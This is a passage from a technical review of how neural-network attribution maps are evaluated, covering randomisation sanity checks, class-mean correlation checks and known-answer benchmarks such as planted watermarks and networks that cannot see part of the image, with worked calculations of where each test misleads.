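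An LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions scored lower than the basic rule, and gave positive scores to regions that lowered the prediction. Toms and colleagues had used a closely related rule in their work on El Niño. A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), tests attribution methods on convolutional networks with synthetic images, and checks whether each method gets the sign of a contribution right.

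Mamalakis and colleagues also averaged the maps with the highest 10% of y values, which gave a pattern like La Niña, and those with the lowest 10%, which gave one like El Niño. They take this as a sign that the data are realistic, but it is also a reason to be cautious about composites, because the slopes were random and not based on how El Niño affects the weather.

The pattern probably comes from the correlations between cells. If y is a linear function of the inputs with weights b, the composite for high values of y is proportional to Σb, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. If one pattern has ten times the variance of another and y depends equally on both, the first is ten times as strong in the composite. El Niño and La Niña dominate the variation in sea-surface temperatures, so they can appear in composites for many outcomes. A familiar pattern in a composite is therefore weak evidence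 about which cells the outcome depends on.

### Learning about the world and learning about the model

Thomas and colleagues recommend methods that agree with other evidence, such as Guided Backpropagation, for learning how brain activity relates to mental states. To learn how a network reaches its decisions, they recommend DeepLIFT SHAP and similar methods.

Agreement is informative for the first aim, especially when the reference comes from separate data. The overlap Wang and colleagues found suggests that the highlighted regions aren't specific to their 502 scans, regardless of how the network used those regions. But if we choose a method because it reproduces known maps, we can't count its agreement with those maps as new evidence.

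Agreement is weaker evidence about the model, and can even be evidence that a map is unfaithful to it. As an invented example, suppose a map is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that 60% of faithful maps and 90% of unfaithful ones agree with the group average. Agreement would then lower the probability that the map is faithful from 50% to 40%. The results of Thomas and colleagues suggest that agreement can be more common among less faithful maps.

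Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In another experiment, Toms and colleagues trained networks to predict whether temperatures at a point on the west coast of North America would be above or below normal. For predictions months ahead, both the networks' maps and the regression maps highlighted the tropical Pacific. For temperatures at the same time as the ocean data, only the networks' maps shifted to the North Pacific. Toms and colleagues took the agreement as support for their methods and the disagreement as a sign that the network had learned more. Other evidence supported this view, since the network was more accurate and earlier research had linked the North Pacific to temperatures in the region. Without such evidence, neither agreement nor disagreement could have counted against the networks' maps.

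Some recent work in weather and climate gives less weight to expected patterns. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) uses a deletion test to select its attribution method and presents an expert's reading of individual weather systems only as anecdotal evidence. The review *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that if we use attributions to choose which correlated inputs to keep, a model can stay accurate without reflecting the correct mechanisms.

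The review also recommends a baseline that represents a physically meaningful neutral state. With normal sea temperatures as the baseline, Integrated Gradients would show what makes an El Niño month different from a normal one. If the baseline were the El Niño composite instead, a month that matched the composite exactly would get a blank attribution map.

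## Randomisation tests

A brain map of group differences or an El Niño composite is the same whatever network we train, so agreement with it can't show that an attribution map depends on the network. Randomisation tests check this dependence by destroying what a network has learned and measuring how much the attribution map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests, one that randomises the network's weights and one that shuffles the training labels. As before, correlations without a source are calculations.

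### Randomising the weights

The weight test has four steps.

1. Compute an attribution map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

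Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and to small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, on the signed scores and on their absolute values. For the ImageNet maps they added two measures designed for images. One compares edge directions, and the other, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. To calibrate the four measures, they compared maps for 50 photographs against random noise, and all gave values close to zero.

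Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues also looked at a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from one made with random weights.

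For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. The outline of a bird also stayed visible for several more stages, because both methods multiply by the input.

Even a plain gradient can show structure in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a rectifier and a sum over all positions. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the gradient at the pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the filter is active. In a uniform area the filter is active at all nine positions or at none, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge it is active at only some of them, so the gradient changes. A random filter therefore produces a map that marks edges, which a reader may mistake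 for evidence that the network has learned something.

### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to fit more than 95% of them. These networks memorised the training set and did no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

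| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more separate patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maps from a network trained on shuffled labels should not highlight the parts of an image that identify its true class. This requirement is too strict for handwritten digits, because the network has to memorise which image has which label, and the images differ only in their strokes. A correct map would probably highlight strokes too.

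Shuffling the labels also changes the class means. Each shuffled class is a random sample of all the images, so its mean is close to the grand mean. With 6,000 images per class, roughly the number in MNIST, each pixel of a shuffled class mean differs from the grand mean by only about 1% of that pixel's standard deviation. The difference between two class means is then almost entirely due to chance, and so is any correlation with it.

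The problem is easier to miss with a plain class mean. In the earlier ten-pixel example, the grand mean correlates at 0.89 with the mean of class A. A map identical to the true mean of A would therefore still score about 0.89 after shuffling, even though the reference no longer contains any information about A.

A more useful test correlates the original class means with maps from the network trained on shuffled labels. This network has not learned which strokes belong to which class, so any correlation beyond chance must come from the images, the architecture or the attribution method.

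### Confounding by the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good attribution method can fail the weight test because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, and a trained network uses it too. Their attribution maps could then be alike even if the method described both networks correctly.

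They call this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images we use to compare the maps. Their remedy is to average the change over several tasks:

effect for image x = Σₜ P(t | x) × (map from a network trained on task t − map from a random network)

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks on which the correct maps for trained and random networks should differ.

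- **Half digits:** they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from cut ones.
- **Digits with shapes:** they added a rectangle or a circle to some images, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both were 99% accurate.
- **Pairs of photographs:** they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 0.77.

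Guided Backpropagation passed each time. On complete digits, its map for the network trained on half digits clearly differed from its map for a random network. On the images with shapes, it highlighted whichever object the network had learned to identify, and on the pairs of photographs it highlighted only the espresso. Maps for a random ResNet-18, or for one pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on the pairs, highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients did equally well on the shapes and the pairs.

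The evidence is a set of pictures without similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't show that the method is safe for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where the maps stayed the same. The averaged test is also easy to pass, because a change on a single task usually makes the average non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld accept that the condition may be too weak to separate existing methods.

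The effect of randomisation depends on the network as well as the task. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised the layers of two ResNet-50 networks, and the maps deteriorated more for the one pretrained on ImageNet than for the one trained from scratch. The paper attributes this to a stronger dependence on learned features. But if the maps of the network trained from scratch located objects less well to begin with, they also had less room to deteriorate.

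### What random top layers leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test ranks methods very differently from an occlusion test. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another. The networks' confidence fell faster with Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, but the weight test gives Guided Backpropagation a worse score than those last three methods.

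Binder and colleagues explain the conflict partly by the fact that randomising only the top layers of a network leaves its lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave it blank before and after randomisation. In VGG-16, they randomised everything above layer 12 and made LRP maps with five sets of random weights. The surface of a lake and a patch of grass stayed blank, while the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick stayed visible.

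Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random, zero-mean Gaussian weights receives 100 activations of size 10 and 100 of size 1. The combined contribution of the small activations will outweigh that of the large ones only about 6% of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single neuron, and argue that regions with strong activations will usually dominate the map whatever the weights above them.

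Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections add a layer's input directly to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated. The LRP maps also barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection, and a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

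These arguments are convincing for the intermediate stages of the test, but they can't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps still hadn't changed at the last stage, when the lower layers were random too. A better explanation is that Guided Backpropagation tends to copy its input, which Nie and colleagues proved for random networks. Such maps may also score too highly on the occlusion test. Blurring removes edges and leaves smooth areas almost unchanged, so an edge detector would probably do well. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is an imperfect standard because it produces partly implausible images.

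A test described as full randomisation can also leave learned weights in place. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises ResNet-50 and a vision transformer from the output down to the input, but keeps the pretrained normalisation layers of both. In the transformer, it also keeps the weights that produce the attention queries, keys and values. Some similarity between the maps at the end of that test could therefore be legitimate.

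### Noise and similarity measures

Binder and colleagues' other criticism is that a noisy map gets a good score for its noise. SSIM multiplies a comparison of the average scores in two patches by the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. The weight test reads low similarity as success, so a method that prints fresh noise each time passes it. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for squared error.

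Noise can greatly reduce the correlation between two maps. Suppose each map consists of a fixed pattern, which doesn't depend on the weights, plus independent noise with nine times the pattern's variance. The correlation between two such maps is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, so the method would appear to depend strongly on the weights. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy in this way, which may be one reason they do well on randomisation tests.

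Other measures have the opposite problem and overstate how similar the maps are. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer that produces its own attribution maps, and the cosine similarity between the maps before and after was 0.963. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. The maps contain only positive scores, and that alone keeps the cosine high. For example, two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.96.

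*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. SSIM between maps from a variant of LRP fell to about 0.45 to 0.56, while the other measures hardly changed. However, randomising only these layers leaves most of the network intact, and Binder and colleagues expect faithful maps to stay similar in that case.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should be used only to decide whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. Even that decision requires a threshold for how much the map must change. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. The method's maps for trained and random networks had an average Pearson correlation of 0.28 on 100 ImageNet photographs. The paper reasonably calls this low, but a comparison with maps for different photographs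 would show how much of the 0.28 comes from the shared input.

### Repaired versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the randomisation test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before measuring similarity. It also randomises the network from the input upwards. In the example with a fixed pattern and noise, averaging 50 maps with independent noise would raise the correlation from 0.10 to 0.85, so the test would show that the pattern doesn't depend on the weights.

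The correction was smaller in their experiments. Gradient methods scored worse after averaging, as expected, while Guided Backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that averaging can remove therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

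ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is less certain, so its attribution maps should be less orderly. Their version of the randomisation test ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, whereas the original test ranked it below both.

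However, entropy does not depend on where the scores are in the map. Suppose a linear model uses only pixel 9 of a ten-pixel image, and we change its weights to use only pixel 10. The correct map now highlights pixel 10 instead of pixel 9, but its histogram stays the same, so the test returns zero. A rise in entropy shows that a map has become less orderly, but not whether it follows the model.

Hedström and colleagues also compared how reliable the three versions are. A reliable test should give stable results after tiny changes to the inputs or weights and different results after large ones. In each of 16 combinations of task and attribution methods, one of the new versions scored highest. But the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 out of 1, and many differences were within the variation between runs. In some settings, the efficient version ranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad below random maps,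 though by small margins.

The attributions from every method they tested changed to some degree, so they conclude that all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass a yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded from the same kind of evidence that Guided Backpropagation fails. A yes-or-no test doesn't settle the disagreement without an agreed threshold for how much change counts as passing.

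### A procedure that prints class means

A procedure that returns the mean image of the model's predicted class scores 1.00 on the correlation check for every input, but its output doesn't show which pixels the model used.

It can also pass the weight test. Suppose a random network is equally likely to predict any of k classes, and the procedure subtracts the grand mean before printing. The printed image stays the same with probability 1/k. Otherwise it becomes the image for another class, which has a correlation of −1/(k − 1) with the first if the classes are equally distinct. The average correlation is

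(1/k) × 1 + ((k − 1)/k) × (−1/(k − 1)) = 0.

This is as good as pure noise, which scores best on the weight test. Without the subtraction, the strokes that classes share would keep the images similar, and the average correlation in the ten-pixel example would be 0.80.

If both maps explain the same class, this procedure produces the same image before and after randomisation, so the correlation is 1.00 and the weight test rejects it. Hedström and colleagues define the test with a fixed class. Yona and Greenfeld define the gradient map for the class each network predicts, and the procedure would pass the test under that definition. Anyone who reports a weight test should therefore state which class the maps explain.

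The label test is less reliable here, even with a fixed class. If the procedure computes its class means from the training labels, shuffling the labels reduces the differences between those means to chance level. The printed image therefore changes, so the procedure passes the test without using the model.

A small change lets the procedure pass both tests with the class held fixed. For a given class, the modified procedure averages the test images that the model assigns to that class and subtracts the average of all test images. If the model is accurate, the result is close to the class-mean difference and scores nearly 1.00 on the correlation check. A network with random weights, or one trained on shuffled labels, assigns the test images to classes differently, so the printed image changes. But the only information the procedure uses about the model is its predictions, so in the earlier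 example with two copies of the label, it would print the same image whether the model used the first copy or the second.

| Procedure | Correlation check | Weight test, predicted class | Weight test, fixed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random noise | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Copy of the input | Passes after averaging | Fails | Fails |
| Class mean minus grand mean | Passes | Passes | Fails |
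| Average of the images assigned to the class, minus the overall average | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of the four procedures measures which pixels the model uses. Passing both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests therefore doesn't establish that a map is faithful, even if the map also scores high on the correlation check. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the tests necessary but not sufficient. A failure is more informative, because if randomisation changes which pixels a network uses and the map stays the same, the map is wrong about the original network, the randomised one, or both.

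### The untrained network as a control

Randomisation also provides the untrained baseline for the correlation check. We make maps for the same images and class with several untrained copies of the network, then compare their correlation scores with the trained network's.

On McClure and colleagues' artificial images, the randomisation control supports the gradient's score, because the gradients of random linear classifiers average to zero. It doesn't support the score for the absolute value of gradient times input when compared with the class mean, since random weights scored higher than the optimal ones. When that method is compared with the difference between class means, training accounts for about half of its score.

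A method can pass the weight test and still fail this control. The earlier calculation showed that two maps can match the class mean equally well yet differ greatly from each other. If one came from a trained network and the other from an untrained one, the weight test would detect a large change, but the control would show that training had added nothing to the score.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) used untrained networks in a similar way to study networks that plan delivery routes. It altered the stop with the highest attribution and counted how often the network's next decision changed. For one type of network, the decision changed about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones. For others, it changed about 3.5 times as often or more. The paper concludes that part of the first network's attribution comes from its architecture.

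The same control has cast doubt on scores for sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. These studies don't concern attribution maps, but they show that a plausible quality score can barely depend on training.

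A small difference between trained and untrained networks doesn't prove that a map is wrong, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give. On centred digits, both networks may respond to the digit, and correct maps for both could match the class mean. The control is more informative on images like their pairs of photographs, because a network that has learned the task should ignore an object that an untrained network responds to. For the correlation check, the objects would need fixed positions, because averaging would otherwise blur them together in the class means.

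## Tests with a known answer

Passing a randomisation test doesn't show that a map is right. Known-answer tests can check this with artificial cases in which the correct map is known. Their designers can control which pixels carry information about the class, plant a feature that an accurate model has to use, or build a network that can't use part of the image. These approaches can give different answers about which map is correct, because some define it by which pixels are associated with the class and others by which pixels the model uses.

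### Answers fixed by the data

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built images of 8 × 8 pixels from three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

The label y is +1 or −1, and the signal pattern a has one blob in the upper left corner and one of the opposite sign in the lower left. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ is random and independent of the label. The last part, η, is correlated noise. The upper right corner carries no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left. The test counts a pixel as correct if the signal pattern is non-zero there.

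They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how often a map ranked a correct pixel above an incorrect one. At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were nearly perfect, activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to the maximum of 1. LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time stayed near 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some methods even gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left.

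The class means in these data are λ₁a and −λ₁a, so the class-mean difference is 2λ₁a, which is non-zero at exactly the correct pixels. A procedure that output the absolute value of this difference would score perfectly, apart from sampling error, without using a model. Wilming and colleagues note that each pixel's covariance with the label is enough to find the correct pixels. This test is therefore nearly the same as the correlation check, except that it uses only whether the class-mean difference is zero at each pixel.

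PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the best methods, produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images but closely matched the average map. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. This isn't necessarily a fault for a linear classifier, since its gradient is also the same for every image.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to nonlinear problems. It has four tasks, which use images containing T and L shapes made of four blocks, as in Tetris. Each task comes with three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs.

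| Task | How the classes differ | Class-mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T added near the top left, or an L near the bottom right | Marks both shapes |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they shrink the background values | Zero if the background averages zero |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L in a random position and rotation | A faint blur |
| Signs | T and L with the same sign, or with opposite signs | Zero |

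Using the class-mean difference as the attribution map would succeed on the linear task and fail on the other three. But if the shapes in the multiplicative task halve the background values, they cut the variance of those pixels to a quarter. A map of the difference in variance between the classes would then show both shapes, again without a model.

In *XAI-TRIS*, popular attribution methods often did not perform significantly better than random maps or edge filters. This result shows that the methods assign importance to many pixels that have no association with the class. The models may have used some of those pixels, since smoothed noise turns background pixels into suppressor variables.

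*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that would run these tests, along with the brain scans with artificial lesions, on any method that researchers submit. They acknowledge that a model may use only some of the pixels that carry class information, and that a map showing only the pixels it uses is equally correct. One of their scores allows for this by measuring the share of a map's attribution that falls on pixels carrying class information, as GECOBench does.

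However, in the earlier example with two copies of the label, a map that gives all the credit to the copy the model ignores would also get a perfect score. A test whose answer is fixed by the data can detect credit given to features that aren't associated with the class, but it can't show which of the associated features the model uses.

Methods may also perform better on these benchmarks than they would in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method on separate validation images before comparing them. If the tuning relied on the known answers, an ordinary user without those answers could not repeat it.

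### Features that the model has to use

To be sure that a model uses a feature, we can remove all other information it could use to predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues did this with photographs of two bird species in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021).

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r and swap it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the birds carry no information about the new label.
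2. Alter part of every photograph that has the first label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or changing its brightness.
3. Train a network on the altered photographs.
4. Measure the share of each map's attribution that falls on the altered region.

At r = 0.5, a network that ignored the alteration would have an expected accuracy of 50%. Its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network this accurate must use the alteration. For an unaltered photograph, the correct region is where the alteration would have been, because the network can use the alteration's absence as evidence for the other label.

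Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. They expected nearly all the attribution to fall on the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best method, SHAP, placed 69% of its attribution on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map with the same score everywhere would have placed 40% there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

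The accuracy of these networks proves that they use the altered region, but they may also use the rest of the image. Suppose the altered region has brightness y + 3d and the rest has brightness d, where y is the label and d is the photograph's lighting. As in the heartbeat example, which has the same two features, the best weights are 1 and −3. A correct gradient map of this perfect model would put only a quarter of its attribution on the altered region. The objection is weaker for a solid watermark, because a network can recognise it without its surroundings.

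A planted feature is also associated with the class, so a procedure that ignores the model can still do well. At r = 0.5, the two classes contain the same mixture of birds, and the class-mean difference shows little except the watermark. If the watermark covers 5% of the image and shifts its pixels by one standard deviation, then with 1,000 training images per class, about 60% of the absolute class-mean difference would fall on the watermark, and the rest would be chance variation elsewhere. The share would approach 100% with more images. Noise that averages to zero would not show up in the class means.

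At higher values of r, the network can use the birds as well. If r = 0.8, the birds alone allow at most 80% accuracy and the watermark alone allows 100%. Adding the watermark raises accuracy by 50 points if it comes first and by at least 20 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is at least 35 of the 50 points, so it should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but its share for the other alterations showed no such trend.

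Reassigning the labels matters because planting a feature doesn't force a model to use it. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier benchmark in which the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those images was highly accurate with the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the correct attribution was uncertain, although the benchmark's designers had assumed it was the background.

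They also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions for text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. A network that was over 97% accurate placed 8.6% of its attention on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Log-odds scores would have identified the two words immediately. But the network combined information from neighbouring words before computing attention, so attention to another word could still carry information about an article.

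### Rules that combine several objects

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested attribution methods on networks trained to follow more complicated rules. Their images have a black background and may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box in random positions. They used seven rules. Two of these, including "output 1 if the large box is present", depend on a single object. The others combine objects. For example, one uses the large box if the small box is present and the letter otherwise.

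Comparing images that differed in only one object confirmed the rule each network used. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on a single mixed test set, because it shows which objects change the output. A method succeeded if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that mattered for the image being explained.

On the two simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, though the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. On the five complex rules, only one method succeeded for every combination of objects, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

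Part of this failure may come from a disagreement about the question. Let s and b be 1 if the small and large boxes are present, and t be 1 if the letter is B. The rule above is then

f = s·b + (1 − s)·t.

For an image with both boxes and a B, the answer key counts the boxes as correct and the letter as wrong. Integrated Gradients from a blank image gives the small box 0, the large box ½ and the letter ½. The letter gets credit because adding it to the blank image would raise the output from 0 to 1, although removing it from the full image would change nothing. Even an exact calculation on a perfect model would therefore put half the attribution on an object that the test counts as wrong.

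In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used images with a known answer to test scores for attribution maps. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the networks were about 99% accurate. They took the pixels of the shape as the correct map and measured each attribution map's cosine similarity with it. Then they checked how well scores that need no correct map agreed with this similarity.

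Average Drop, a common score, agreed least. It keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything gets the best possible result. A new score that combines a deletion test with two other measures did best on these images. On a second benchmark of artificial birds, it did about as well as the deletion test alone.

The shape's pixels are a reasonable but inexact answer key here. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to use the pixels inside the outline. If the key marks only the outline, a map that highlights the outline and the inside equally loses points for highlighting pixels that the network probably uses. When the outline makes up a quarter of the circle's area, that map's cosine similarity to the key is only 0.50.

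A similar experiment could test the correlation check as a score if the shapes stayed in fixed positions.

### Networks that can't see part of the image

The surest way to know that a network doesn't use a pixel is to disconnect that pixel from the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau did this by permanently setting some weights in a version of VGG-16 to zero, so that the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, this network had the correct class among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

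The researchers then made images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the hidden part. Seven of the eight methods related to Grad-CAM highlighted the hidden part to some extent. The researchers measured this by dividing the length of the map vector in the hidden part by the length of the whole vector.

| Method | Score for the hidden part |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.00 |
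| Score-CAM | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.29 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.33 |
| EigenCAM | 0.52 |

Each number is the square root of the hidden part's share of the map's squared scores, not its share of the attribution. A map with the same score everywhere would get 0.49, the square root of 0.24, because the hidden part covers 24% of the image. Grad-CAM's 0.23 means that about 5% of its map's squared scores fell in the hidden part. Grad-CAM's error is definite but modest, while EigenCAM did slightly worse than a uniform map.

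Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 1 at both a visible and a hidden position, with gradients of 2 and 0 respectively. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 1. HiResCAM multiplies the activation by the gradient at each position, so its scores are 2 and 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the hidden part of the image isn't blank.

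Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but its maps can assign importance to pixels that the network never uses.

When the network's architecture disconnects some pixels from the output, we know for certain that those pixels don't matter, but the test covers only them. A map that leaves the disconnected bottom of the image blank passes, whatever it highlights above. The plain gradient always passes because it is zero for any pixel that can't affect the output.

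### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In all the tests so far, a map can do well by reflecting the data rather than the model. A better test of whether maps reflect the model is to compare maps of the same images from models that have learned different things. Clark and colleagues did this in the watermark experiment described earlier as an example of shortcut learning. Besides the networks trained with watermarks mostly on dog images and those trained with watermarks equally on both classes, they trained a third group without watermarks. The performance measure is again AUROC, on which guessing would score 0.5.

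| Training images | Tested with mostly dogs marked | Tested with both classes marked equally | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dogs marked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Both classes marked equally | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Each entry averages 25 networks.

The researchers then used five methods to make maps for every test image, with and without the watermark. They took the absolute values of the scores and divided the average for the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the watermark gets no more attribution per pixel than the rest of the image. The next table gives the ratios for cat images with the watermark. Of the two versions of LRP, one uses the basic rule with a small stabilising constant, and the other treats positive and negative contributions separately.

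| Method | Mostly dogs marked in training | Both classes marked equally | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, separate signs | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter, no model | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw image, no model | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

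All five methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. Without a watermark in the image, the ratios for the same area were close to 1. A user could not have told from the highlighted watermark whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs. An edge filter, which uses no information about the network, highlighted the watermark about as strongly as most of the methods did. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

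The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the training images had linked the watermark to dogs or included it equally in both classes. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test image, which they call its salience.

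Percentages of variance make this contrast look larger than it is, because variance depends on the square of an effect. For the basic LRP rule on cat images, a watermark in the test image raised the ratio by an average of 0.74, and training that linked the watermark to dogs raised it by 0.15. The first effect was about five times as large but accounted for about 24 times as much variance. For LRP with separate signs, adding the watermark raised the ratio by 1.10 in the networks that relied on it and by 0.79 in those trained on the equal mix. The maps therefore contained some information about what the networks had learned, though probably too little to help someone looking at a single map.

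The correlation check could hide this problem. When 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have a watermark, the class-mean difference contains the watermark at 60% of its full strength. When both classes have the watermark equally often, it cancels out. A map that highlights the watermark would then score well for the first group of networks and badly for the second. This gap in scores would come from the reference image rather than the maps, though it would look as though the check had detected the shortcut.

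### Inverted colours and lightness

The watermark is bright and full of sharp edges. To find out which property mattered, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted values, so that 0 meant the brightest colour and 1 the darkest. The images and the networks' performance were essentially unchanged. DeconvNet and LRP with separate signs still highlighted the watermark, as did the edge filter. With the basic LRP rule and Gradient SHAP, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks.

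The earlier example with inverted artificial images shows how this can happen without any change in what the model does. After inversion, methods that multiply by the input compare each pixel with white instead of black. In a linear model, a pixel with a brightness of 0.9 becomes 0.1, so its absolute score under gradient times input falls to a ninth of its original value.

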